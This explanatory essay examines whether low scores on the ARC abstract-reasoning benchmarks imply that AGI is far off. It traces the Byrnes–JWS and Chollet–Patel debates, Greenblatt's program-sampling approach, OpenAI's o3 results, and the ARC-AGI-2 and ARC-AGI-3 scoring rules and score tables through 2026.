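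Byrnes gave two examples of writers who he thought had conflated the questions. The first, Venkatesh Rao, argued that a model trained on internet text would not become a powerful agent, but that an AI trained with a robot body might. By Byrnes's account, Rao treated this as enough to dismiss the danger. Byrnes replied that if AI needs robot bodies to become powerful, somebody will build AIs with robot bodies, and whether those would be dangerous remains an open question. The second was Sarah Constantin, who wrote a post called "Why I am not an AI doomer". Byrnes thought it should have had a different title, because Constantin agreed that AGI was possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making it value human life would be difficult or even impossible. She disagreed only with the claim that scaling up LLMs would produce AGI soon.

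In June 2026 Byrnes added a note saying that he stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess programs keep improving, with each new version of Stockfish easily beating the last, but they won't take over the world. On a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, they would get stuck at 50%. He now preferred to say that LLMs might keep getting better at some things while always being bad at others that matter for transforming the world. His example also shows why an average score can be a poor guide to a system's limits, since the score can stop rising while the system is still improving quickly at half of what the test covers.

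### The aliens and the meteors

In his reply to JWS, Byrnes put the argument as a story. A species of very capable and ambitious aliens will almost certainly reach Earth eventually. They are far better at science than Einstein and at business than Jeff Bezos, and they will arrive in huge and growing numbers. Nobody knows when they will come or whether they will care about human welfare. People have warned about them for decades, but hardly anyone listens.

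Then a scientist, Dr S, points to some dots in the sky. He says they may be the aliens, could arrive in five to ten years, and will have specific properties. Suddenly everyone is interested in the dots and in preparing for aliens. But Dr S turns out to be wrong. The dots are small meteors, which might do some damage but nothing unprecedented.

In Byrnes's analogy, the aliens stand for AGI, the dots for LLMs, and Dr S for someone who says that LLMs will become AGI with no new ideas. Byrnes thought Dr S's mistake wasn't strong evidence against preparing for aliens, because it only puts everyone back where they were before Dr S spoke.

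Whether that is right depends on why people expected aliens. If the dots turn out to be meteors, people who already had good reasons to expect aliens still have those reasons, while people who began to worry only because of Dr S no longer have any. Byrnes was in the first group, since he based his expectation on the fact that brains exist and run some algorithm that people could eventually reproduce. Many people who became interested in AI risk after ChatGPT may be in the second group, and for them JWS's conclusion is quite reasonable.

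Byrnes also answered the claim that nobody can prepare for an unknown machine. He listed three kinds of useful work:

- Technical research on AI that works like the brain. Scientists don't fully understand the brain's algorithm, but they know a good deal about it, so it provides one fairly specific scenario to plan for. He added that some safety projects would help with AGI of any design.
- Explaining the basic issues to influential people, many of whom confidently deny that human extinction is even possible or that controlling AGI would be difficult.
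- Building institutions through which companies and governments can cooperate on safety as AGI approaches, whenever that is.

The last two don't depend on knowing how AGI will work, so they are a good answer to JWS's strong wording about cluelessness. The first is more speculative, because AGI may resemble the brain no more than it resembles an LLM. Byrnes agreed with part of JWS's complaint. He thought many AI safety researchers were far too ready to guess from today's LLMs what the first AGI would be good at, how much computing power it would need and which company would build it.

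Byrnes offered a charitable explanation for why some researchers concentrate on LLMs even if they doubt that LLMs will become AGI. If LLMs do become AGI, it will probably happen sooner than AGI by another route, and researchers can already study the systems involved. Someone who thinks Chollet is probably right might therefore still do the most good by preparing for the possibility that he is wrong.

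### "Far off" turned out to mean the 2040s

Byrnes then questioned whether doubts about LLMs implied a long wait for AGI. He compared Chollet's forecast of 2038 to 2048 with that of Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher who was worried about the risks. By his account, Cotra gave a median date of 2050, meaning she thought AGI was as likely to arrive before that year as after it. Chollet therefore expected AGI slightly sooner than Cotra did, although his views were supposed to undermine concerns like hers. Byrnes said that Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher who was confident that LLMs would not become AGI, had roughly similar expectations.

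The comparison with Cotra depends on which of her forecasts one uses, because JWS had named her as one of several people at Open Philanthropy who had recently moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. But Chollet's dates support Byrnes's point even without that comparison. They fall 14 to 24 years after the interview with Patel, well within the lifetimes of most people alive then. If AGI is dangerous, that is not obviously enough time to learn how to control it.

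In his 2023 post, Byrnes was fairly confident that transformative AI would not arrive in 2023, and somewhat less confident about 2024. For later years, he thought people who doubted LLMs should be steadily less certain that it would not arrive. The field had changed completely in the previous 10 or 20 years, and he thought another 10 or 20 would be more than enough for researchers to invent a new technique, refine it and scale it up. In his reply to JWS, he recalled that thirty years earlier, deep learning had been an obscure corner of AI and people had boasted about home computers with 8 megabytes of memory.

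The second step of the argument from low scores is therefore weaker than it first appears. Chollet's account of LLMs gives a reason to doubt forecasts that scale alone will produce AGI within a few years. It gives much less reason to expect AGI to take many decades, and Chollet himself did not expect that.

### If one idea is missing, it could arrive suddenly

If AGI requires a missing idea, its arrival is also harder to predict, and it could come sooner as well as later. Progress that depended only on scale would be limited by how fast companies can build data centres and collect data, which outsiders can follow, but someone could have the missing idea at any time.

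To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI needs one new idea, and each year there is a 3% chance that someone will find it. The median wait is then about 23 years. Counting from 2024, that gives 2047, close to the end of Chollet's range. But there is also a 14% chance that someone finds the idea within five years and a 26% chance within ten. Someone who expects steady growth in computing power to produce AGI in 2047 might consider an arrival before 2030 almost impossible. Both forecasts have the same middle date, but only the first gives a reason to prepare early.

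A working system could also follow soon after the idea if the necessary computers already exist, and Byrnes thought they probably did. He estimated that a human brain does fewer calculations per second than a single good graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs LLMs. With better algorithms, he expected the computing power used for GPT-4, or much less, to be plenty. Such estimates are uncertain because nobody knows which of the brain's processes an AI would have to reproduce. Byrnes also allowed 10 or 20 years for new methods, which suggests he didn't expect a single insight to produce AGI immediately.

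The possibility of a breakthrough can make a forecast for AGI later or earlier, depending on whether the forecaster thinks AGI requires one. Chollet thought it required a new idea, so he expected delay while that idea was missing. According to Byrnes, Cotra left breakthroughs out of her model because she thought AGI could be built without them, so she took the chance of one as a reason that AGI might arrive sooner than she had forecast.

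This is a problem for Knoop's proposal to base policy on what systems can already do. He thought AGI needed new ideas, but he expected it to arrive in small steps. If he was right about the steps, test scores would rise slowly and lawmakers would have time to respond. But if a single idea supplied most of the missing ability, scores might stay low until shortly before systems became dangerous. A low score shows that the systems tested don't have the ability yet, but not how close anyone is to building one that does.

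Byrnes drew unusual policy conclusions from the same reasoning. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, was campaigning for a pause in training the largest AI models. Byrnes thought a pause would probably help if scaled-up LLMs were the route to transformative AI, but would probably do harm if they weren't, because researchers unable to build bigger models would work harder on finding better algorithms. He preferred to ask researchers not to publish ideas that might lead to transformative AI, although he doubted this would gain much time.

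Chollet and Byrnes agreed that an important idea was missing, but Byrnes hoped that people would take their time finding it. Chollet was trying to get people to find it through ARC Prize, which offers money for new ideas and encourages people to share them.

### JWS's answers, and where the exchange ended

JWS objected to the first line of the story about the aliens, replying that nobody knows such aliens are on their way and there is no sign of them in the sky. If Dr S had been right and someone had spotted them, JWS said, preparing would be a primary concern. But after looking through the telescope and seeing meteors, JWS would be very upset to find effective altruists still raising money for a giant anti-alien laser instead of spending it on malaria bednets, reducing animal suffering or preventing nuclear war.

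JWS also suspected that a real AGI would maintain and reproduce itself somewhat as living things do, and so might be quite unlike the single-minded machines in many disaster scenarios. JWS called this idea highly speculative and would not have bet humanity's future on it if aliens had been in sight.

Another commenter asked whether JWS's view was that AGI had a less than 10% chance of arriving within 50 years. The commenter thought that even if AGI took a long time, it would be hard to find a larger source of existential risk than AI, with biological threats the main candidate. They granted that if AGI was far off, technical safety research might look weaker than other ways of making AI go well.

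JWS declined to give a probability, saying the uncertainty was so deep that it was unclear whether probabilities made sense at all. Most of the arguments, JWS said, either relied on other people's estimates or extended straight lines on graphs. JWS also thought that the case for AI safety's overwhelming importance depended on strong philosophical beliefs about what is valuable and what the future would be like after AGI, and that its supporters had done little to justify those beliefs when there were proven ways to help people now.

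This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to know that AI safety comes first. It is a weaker reason to rank AI safety lower, because someone who can't estimate the chance of AGI can't say that the chance is small either. JWS's case for bednets was that researchers have measured how many lives they save, while nobody could measure the effect of Byrnes's projects. An ARC score can't resolve disagreement about how much weight to give that difference when spending money under uncertainty.

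The exchange with Byrnes ended without agreement. JWS did not reply to Byrnes's last comment, the one comparing Chollet's forecast with Cotra's. By then both had softened their positions in places. JWS admitted that handing power to complicated combinations of unintelligent systems was "perhaps my greatest fear", and Byrnes, in a discussion below his own post, had become less sure that LLMs were too weak to overthrow humanity.

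JWS had a longer conversation under the same essay with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had been testing how well an LLM could do on ARC. Before leaving the conversation, JWS predicted that in the near future, systems built mainly on LLMs would not develop goals and plans without human direction, become good at controlling robots in unfamiliar places, or make science and AI research accelerate exponentially. JWS conceded that a new breakthrough could change everything, but thought that nobody could predict one. JWS also promised to reconsider if a system beat ARC within the contest's rules, though any new conclusion would depend on how the system had done it.

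## The case that existing methods would close the gap, and OpenAI's o3

Another, more ordinary explanation for low ARC scores was that LLMs could not yet solve the puzzles but would once they were larger and developers had made a few modest additions. Patel argued for this in his June 2024 interview with Chollet, and six months later OpenAI produced a result that tested both men's expectations.

### Why low scores might mark a stage

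Patel began with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common intelligence test in which people work out which shape completes a pattern. He said that questions half of people get wrong can look trivial to the other half. Since all of these people have general intelligence, he argued, fairly small differences between brains can separate people who miss such questions from people who get them all right. Jack Cole's small model had already reached about 35% on ARC. Patel thought this put LLMs on the same scale as people, and he expected them to move up it soon.

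Chollet drew the opposite lesson from human differences. He said they were mostly genetic and that no amount of training data would turn an unintelligent person into Einstein, so the difference must lie in the brain's design. Patel thought size mattered too. He estimated that the largest LLMs had under a trillion weights and the human brain had 10 to 30 trillion connections. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how many weights are equivalent to one connection, but it gave him a reason to expect more from larger models.

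Patel also thought that larger models generalize better. GPT-4, for example, could do school arithmetic that GPT-2 could not. Because a network has limited room, it stores one general method in place of many special cases. Patel cited "grokking", in which a small network learning a type of addition first memorizes its examples and then, after much longer training, switches to a method that works on new numbers. He argued that a large enough model should find methods that cover many skills, and eventually the general ability to learn new skills.

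Chollet accepted much of this, including that larger models need fewer examples to learn a new pattern if it resembles what they already know. But he thought they would still generalize only locally, however large they became. He said GPT-4 had more skills than earlier models but "the same degree of generalization".

The two differed most over what developers would have to add. Patel's friends who expected AGI within a few years agreed that scale was not enough. They thought a model also needed to work through problems deliberately, which psychologists call System 2 thinking. They planned to add this ability through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to success. The model would write out its reasoning, and training would favour reasoning that ended in a correct answer. They considered this fairly straightforward and expected it within a couple of years. Chollet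 said of the missing component, "It is everything." He thought building a large memory was the easy part and deliberate reasoning was the "very hard and unobvious part".

Scores on several other tests had crept up for years and then shot towards 100%, which supported Patel's view. He explained this pattern by reliability. A model may find the right solution once in 1,000 tries, then once in 100, then once in 10, and its score barely moves until the last stage. A commenter on *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* added that researchers had called earlier tests fundamentally hard for LLMs, but the next generation of models had done much better. The commenter thought that treating ARC as the one true test of intelligence was partly survivorship bias, since ARC stood out because LLMs had not beaten it yet.

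In another Effective Altruism Forum discussion that June, a commenter guessed that LLMs were "within spitting distance" of solving ARC with good scaffolding (the prompts and software around a model), but "way off" without it. Guesses for when someone would build a working system ranged from "it's already happened" to two or three more years.

### Greenblatt's thousands of programs

Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who later debated with JWS, had heard about ARC from Patel before the interview. He and a friend stayed up that night prompting Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and reported 25% on public tasks. Within about a week he had reached 50% on the public evaluation set with OpenAI's GPT-4o. His method worked roughly as follows:

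1. He turned each puzzle's grids into text, because GPT-4o was unreliable at reading images, and added some automatically extracted features of the grids.
2. He wrote a long prompt containing other ARC puzzles, with the reasoning from input to output spelled out step by step.
3. GPT-4o reasoned about the new puzzle and wrote a short Python program that was supposed to carry out the rule. It did this thousands of times for each puzzle.
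4. A computer ran every program on the example inputs and rejected those that did not reproduce the example outputs.
5. The programs that passed then supplied the answers for the test input.

In the falling-cells puzzle described earlier, a program that sends every cell to the bottom row passes the first two examples but fails the third, where one cell has to land on top of another. A program that handles stacking passes all three.

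Because the examples filter out bad programs, GPT-4o doesn't have to be right very often. If one program in 1,000 were correct, the chance of getting at least one correct program would be about 10% with 100 programs and about 87% with 2,048. This is another form of Patel's point about reliability, since a model can produce correct answers too rarely to score well and still be useful in a system that can identify them.

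However, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) notes that Greenblatt's accuracy rose linearly only as the number of programs grew exponentially. The foundation estimated that beating the test by generating and checking programs would take more than 100 million programs per task. It also pointed out that brute-force search without AI could solve at least half of ARC-AGI-1.

Some people announced the result as a jump in the record from 34% to 50% in six days. That was a mistake, because the 34% came from Cole's team on the private set, and Greenblatt had assumed that the public and private tasks were equally difficult. They weren't. The public tasks were also on GitHub, a site for sharing code that AI companies use for training data, so GPT-4o might have seen some of the answers. ARC Prize's tests that September showed how much the choice of set could matter, although they used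 the semi-private set, not the private one:

| Model, with ARC Prize's standard prompt | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 21.2% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% |
| o1-mini | 12.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

Greenblatt also had far more computing power than the contest allowed. He estimated that he used about 1,000 times as much per problem as Cole's team, and he spent about $40,000 on access to GPT-4o. ARC Prize later credited him with 43% on its leaderboard for commercial models, for a run that used 2,048 programs per task. His result is more fairly compared with GPT-4o's own score on the same public tasks, which his additions raised from 9% to about 50% without changing the model.

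JWS thought most of the credit belonged to Greenblatt, who had written the prompts and chosen how to present the grids, and joked that the solver was really "Ryan-GPT". Greenblatt answered that his code would be almost useless with GPT-2 or GPT-3, which can barely program. He compared JWS's view to saying that people never reached the Moon, because it was really people plus culture, organisations and science. JWS still thought the distinction was worth making, because developers can make an LLM larger or train it for longer, but can't easily scale up a system designed around one kind of puzzle.

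JWS's point about generality is good, and Greenblatt largely shared it. He wrote that a lot of effort could massively raise ARC scores without improving a model's performance on more realistic tasks. But his experiment is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs can only retrieve stored programs. Unless leaked answers explain a large share of the score, GPT-4o wrote correct programs for many puzzles it had never seen.

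The two also disagreed about whether GPT-4o learns anything while it reads a puzzle. JWS thought it doesn't, because its weights stay fixed and a new session keeps nothing from the last one. Greenblatt replied that the model's internal activity changes as it reads, and compared this to what a person holds in mind for less than a minute. If that counts as learning, fixed weights are a weaker argument against LLMs than Chollet had suggested.

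A developer read Greenblatt's post, tried a related approach with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and took first place on the same leaderboard (*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*).

### OpenAI trains models to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. It resembled what Patel's friends had described, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chains of reasoning. It did only about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ARC's public tasks and took roughly ten times as long.

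ARC Prize concluded that OpenAI had moved from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning, but was still fitting a curve to data. It expected systems like o1 to keep struggling with problems that need brand-new reasoning. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post from June 2024, asked whether LLMs' failures at general reasoning were real and, if so, whether scale or scaffolding would fix them. An update four months later rated o1 more highly than ARC Prize did. It said that o1-preview did much better on planning puzzles about stacking blocks, even in a disguised version, and that this was significant evidence that LLMs could reason generally.

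OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, with results that ARC Prize had checked. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports tests at two levels of computing power, which differ in the number of samples, or separate attempts, the system made at each task before submitting an answer.

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
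| Semi-private set (100 tasks) | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation set (400 tasks) | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Time per semi-private task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per semi-private task | $26 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize has revised the costs more than once, and these figures assume the price of a later model, o3-pro. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the 400 public tasks cost $6,677 at the lower setting, or about $17 each. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. According to the published totals, each sample ran to about 56,000 tokens, or fragments of text, at both settings, so OpenAI spent the extra money on more attempts, not longer ones. Making about 170 times as many attempts raised the score by 12 percentage points.

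Even at the cheaper setting, o3 scored far higher than any LLM had on its own. Larger models had raised LLM scores from zero with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In June, Chollet had told Patel that he was "pretty skeptical" an LLM would reach 80% within a year. Six months later, o3 passed 80% at the higher setting.

Chollet had also said that such a score would mean much less if developers had trained the model to anticipate the test. OpenAI said it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, which would be about 300 puzzles. That is far less than the brute-force practice on millions of puzzles that he had in mind. But OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

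### The o3 that people could use

OpenAI released a model called o3 to the public in April 2025, and it did considerably worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives its scores on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 as 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium it returned no answer for seven of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked those as wrong. At the high setting it answered only 37 tasks. ARC Prize did not count that run, because the model tended to return answers to easier tasks first.

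OpenAI confirmed that the new model was different from the one in December. It used less computing power, could read images, and had extra training for chat and other products. OpenAI also said it had not trained the new model directly on ARC, although ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure likely. With so many differences, nobody can say how much of the December model's score came from training on ARC tasks.

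The released version of o3 scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o's 5%, without direct training on ARC or hundreds of attempts at each puzzle. Most of the advance was therefore probably real, though the 87.5% figure overstated what customers would soon be able to use.

### Breakthrough, but of what kind?

Chollet wrote ARC Prize's account of the December result. He called it "a genuine breakthrough" and said that people would have to revise all their intuitions about AI's abilities. He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. Even at the higher setting, it missed about 9% of the public puzzles, and he described those as straightforward for people. He said we would know AGI had arrived when nobody could create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

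His explanation was that o3, unlike earlier LLMs, could combine stored pieces of knowledge into a new program. He suggested that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, much as a chess program explores possible moves, while a second model judged which chains looked promising. He described each chain as a program written in ordinary language.

This was close to the combination of search and deep learning that he had recommended to Patel, but he saw two differences. A computer can check a Python program by running it, as Greenblatt's system did, but only another model can judge a chain of reasoning in words, and that model may be wrong about unfamiliar problems. He also thought that o3 depended on examples of reasoning from human experts and could not teach itself from scratch.

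Chollet admitted that he was speculating about how o3 worked. In September, ARC Prize had described o1 as another way of fitting a curve to data. In December, he wrote that OpenAI's "o series" had supplied the missing ability. OpenAI had not published o3's design in the meantime, so he changed his mind mainly because of the score. That is reasonable, but it makes his account of how o3 worked weak evidence about what OpenAI had added.

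Melanie Mitchell asked how o3 had achieved its result. Her later ConceptARC study with Beger and others found that when the released o3 produced a correct grid, it usually, but not always, gave the intended rule as well.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the International AI Safety Report, added a note about o3 when the report came out in January 2025, because the text had been finished before OpenAI announced the model. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract-reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He took this, together with o3's results in programming and science, as a sign that progress might stay fast or accelerate, with potentially profound implications for the risks of AI.

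Bengio's reasoning applies the argument from low scores to a high score. Anyone who had taken a score of 5% as a reason to expect slow progress had to accept 87.5% as a reason to expect faster progress. Neither inference requires that solving coloured puzzles be dangerous in itself. Bengio also noted that the public had no information yet about what o3 could do in the real world.

### How the forecasts moved

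In his December 2024 post, Chollet told readers to expect abilities like o3's to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline", but he did not replace his earlier forecast of 2038 to 2048.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, the best models scored below 1%. Chollet said then that any rapid improvement on it would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. That September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. Chollet then said that progress had been twice as fast as he had expected and moved his forecast for AGI closer, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The magazine did not give his new date.

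Greenblatt moved in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. He had thought that 2025 might bring a sudden acceleration, but by August he judged that progress on software tasks had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

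The two forecasts are for different milestones, and Greenblatt made his a year before the results that impressed Chollet. Still, they show that o3 did not simply turn sceptics into believers in imminent AGI. Chollet shortened his forecast because of results on tests he had named in advance. Greenblatt had never doubted that LLMs could solve ARC puzzles, and he lengthened his forecast after a less eventful year than he had feared.

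### Did o3 refute the sceptics?

Chollet considered o3 proof that "architecture is everything", since more computing power could not have brought GPT-4 to the same score. The Decoder later wrote that he believed ARC-AGI-1 had revealed the limitations of scaling. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols as well as neural networks, felt similarly vindicated by GPT-6 Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he welcomed evidence that the system builds symbolic models of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but said nobody yet knew how robust this ability was.

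The record supports Chollet's claim that larger models trained in the old way were not enough. Their scores rose five points in four years, and the large gains came after OpenAI trained models to reason before answering. But Patel's friends had also said that scale would need something added to it. They disagreed with Chollet about how hard that addition would be to find, and their prediction was much better than his. They had named reinforcement learning on written reasoning, and OpenAI announced a model of this kind three months after the interview and a far stronger one three months after that.

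Chollet had also expected the solution to be mainly a program-search system, guided by deep learning. He could describe o3 as such a system only by counting written reasoning as a program. That may be useful, but it stretches his original prediction. A simpler description is that OpenAI kept the language model and changed how it was trained and how much computation it used on each problem.

JWS's distinction between an LLM and a system built around one supports the same conclusion. Greenblatt's prompts and grid descriptions were specific to ARC, so his success could be credited to their designer. OpenAI built o3 as a general model. It also did well at programming and science, and its score rose when it made more attempts. It was expensive, and OpenAI had trained it on some ARC tasks, but it was much closer to an improved LLM than to a special-purpose puzzle solver.

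This result undercuts the argument that dangerous AI is far off because current AI lacks a key ability. That argument assumed that the missing piece would be hard to find, and for the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 it wasn't. The result was weaker evidence that AGI was close, because the released o3 still scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

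## How long the gap lasted on the harder versions

ARC-AGI-1 is a single case, and a sceptic could reply that its puzzles turned out to be too simple. ARC Prize has since released two harder versions, ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The leading models at first scored close to zero on both. Each version is therefore another test of the second step of the argument from low scores, that a large gap between people and machines means AGI is far off.

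### Longer puzzles in the same format

The main change in ARC-AGI-2 was that solvers had to think for longer. According to ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3*, people need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 for an ARC-AGI-2 task. Besides combining rules, a solver may have to notice that a shape stands for something else.

To see the difference, imagine a harder version of the falling-cells puzzle. A coloured bar along one edge of the grid shows which way the cells fall, and two cells of the same colour vanish if they end up touching. Each rule is simple, but the solver has to work out both from the same few examples, and each makes the other harder to work out. For example, a cell that has vanished no longer shows which way it fell.

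ARC Prize required at least two people to solve each ARC-AGI-2 task, out of about nine or ten who tried it, which leaves "human level" rather vague. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an independent study in which 1,729 online workers tried ARC-AGI-1. They averaged 64% on the public evaluation set, but for 99% of its tasks, at least one of the ten workers assigned to the task solved it. A machine that scored 80% would therefore do much better than the average worker but much worse than the ten workers combined.

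### From under 3% to above 90%

The reasoning models of early 2025 did poorly on the new puzzles, and the released version of o3 scored below 3%. That year's public contest drew 1,455 teams, and a team from the chip maker NVIDIA won it with 24%. Its entry was a model of 4 billion weights that had been trained on computer-generated puzzles and used test-time training, as Jack Cole's team had done on ARC-AGI-1. No team reached the 85% needed for the grand prize.

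Commercial systems improved much faster than the contest entries. IntuitionLabs, a company blog, reports that ARC Prize confirmed a score of 54% on 5 December 2025 for Poetiq, a company whose system repeatedly refined a model's answers. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 83.3% in March 2026, a year after the test came out. ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated table of model scores, lists later scores of 89.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June, 92.5% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

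The contest entries, which run offline and so can't use GPT or Claude, caught up a few months later. ARC Prize requires the winners to publish their code. On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen, competing for the Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit project in Austria, had won with 91.25%. The initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, reports that four teams passed 85%. The winning score rose by 67 percentage points in the year between the two contests' deadlines.

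Small systems had improved too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored about 36% on the contest's public leaderboard. The 2025 winner, which was about fifty times larger, scored 24%, but on the separate set of tasks that decides the prizes, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, moves can include pressing one of up to five keys, undoing, and clicking on a cell. The picture changes after each move, sometimes with a short animation, and then stays still until the next one, so quick reflexes don't help. A model receives a brief prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but it isn't told what counts as winning or what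 the keys do.

In a game called cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to work out that the picture in the top left corner is a target, then line up the container and dip it so that the paint reproduces it. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, an account of ARC Prize's tests from May 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 understood the rotating key by its fourth move and the pouring key by its sixth, but never put the two together.

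According to ARC Prize, the games require exploring, working out how the game works, deciding what to aim for, and planning the moves. The player has to act to get information, and some of those actions will be wasted. The examples in the grid puzzles supplied all the available information, and the solver always knew what kind of answer to produce.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction that a player may pass by luck, while the later ones combine rules that the player should have learned along the way. To rule out luck on the later levels, the designers ran a program that made a million random moves and required that it beat no level but the first.

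The designers also tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects, and no conventions such as green for "go". Each had to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. The designers treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. Only 25 games are public, and the 110 hidden ones are harder and deliberately different from them.

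### How ARC Prize scores the games

On the grid puzzles an answer is right or wrong. ARC-AGI-3 also measures how many moves a system needs compared with a person who is seeing the game for the first time. The score for each completed level is:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If the human figure is 10 moves and the AI also takes 10, it gets 100% for the level. If it takes 20, it gets 25%, and if it takes 100, it gets (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. A level it doesn't finish scores zero. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer before a move doesn't lower the score. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise systems that find the solution by trying everything.

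Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the game's score and the last is worth 5/15, so a system that finishes only the first four can get at most 10/15, or about 67%. The final score is the average over all games.

Descriptions of the human figure differ because ARC Prize changed how it is calculated. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the figure at launch was the move count of the second-best player out of ten, and no level could score more than 100%. In April 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a switch to the median player on each level and an increase in the cap to 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* specifies that the median includes only people who finished the level and that, when their number is even, the slower of the middle two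 is used.

Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 16 and 30 moves, and an AI takes 20. The old rule compares the AI with the person who took 10 moves and gives it a score of 25%, while the new rule compares it with the person who took 14 and gives it 49%.

ARC Prize had two reasons for the change. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest possible move count out of reach, and the old baseline penalized that heavily. The cap also kept some players below 100% overall even though they had beaten the human figure by a wide margin on every level but one. The higher cap lets a very good level make up for a slightly poor one, although the score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

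### What a score below 1% meant

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported the starting scores: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The comparison is misleading because the two numbers measure different things. The 100% means that at least two people finished each game, while the 0.26% is an average of squared move ratios.

The figures ARC Prize published for the 25 public games add up to 342 attempts by people, of which 145, or 42%, reached the end. In one game, ka59, three of ten players finished and three didn't complete a single level. Even if all ten had played with perfect efficiency as far as they got, the scoring rule would have limited their average to about 44%. The hidden games are harder for people as well.

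Forum user momom2 called the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking" (choosing statistics to produce a striking result) in *momom2's Shortform*. The complaint is fair for the human figure, because ARC Prize has not published the score an average participant would get under the rule it applies to machines. For most of the games, that score would be well below 100%.

The complaint doesn't explain why the models did so badly, though. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. In the example of 10 moves against 100, an official test would end after 50. The lowest score for finishing a level is therefore (1 ÷ 5)², or 4%, and a player that finished every level but used all the allowed moves each time would score 4% overall.

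Under the revised rule, the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. It must have failed at least seven eighths of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily. Without the squaring, its score would have been at most 2.5%. A score below 1% therefore meant that the models couldn't play most of the games, but not that they were hundreds of times less intelligent than a person. It also didn't show how much they would have to improve before they could play.

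### From under 1% to 100%

The scores hardly moved for three months and then rose very quickly. The table lists them separately for ARC Prize's two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness is the same for every model, while the Provider Adapter lets a model keep its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize started reporting both in September.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
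|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report on the December results. ARC Prize's table lists one score per model, without the harness used. Its scores for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra match the Provider Adapter results in other sources, so the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is probably a Provider Adapter score too.

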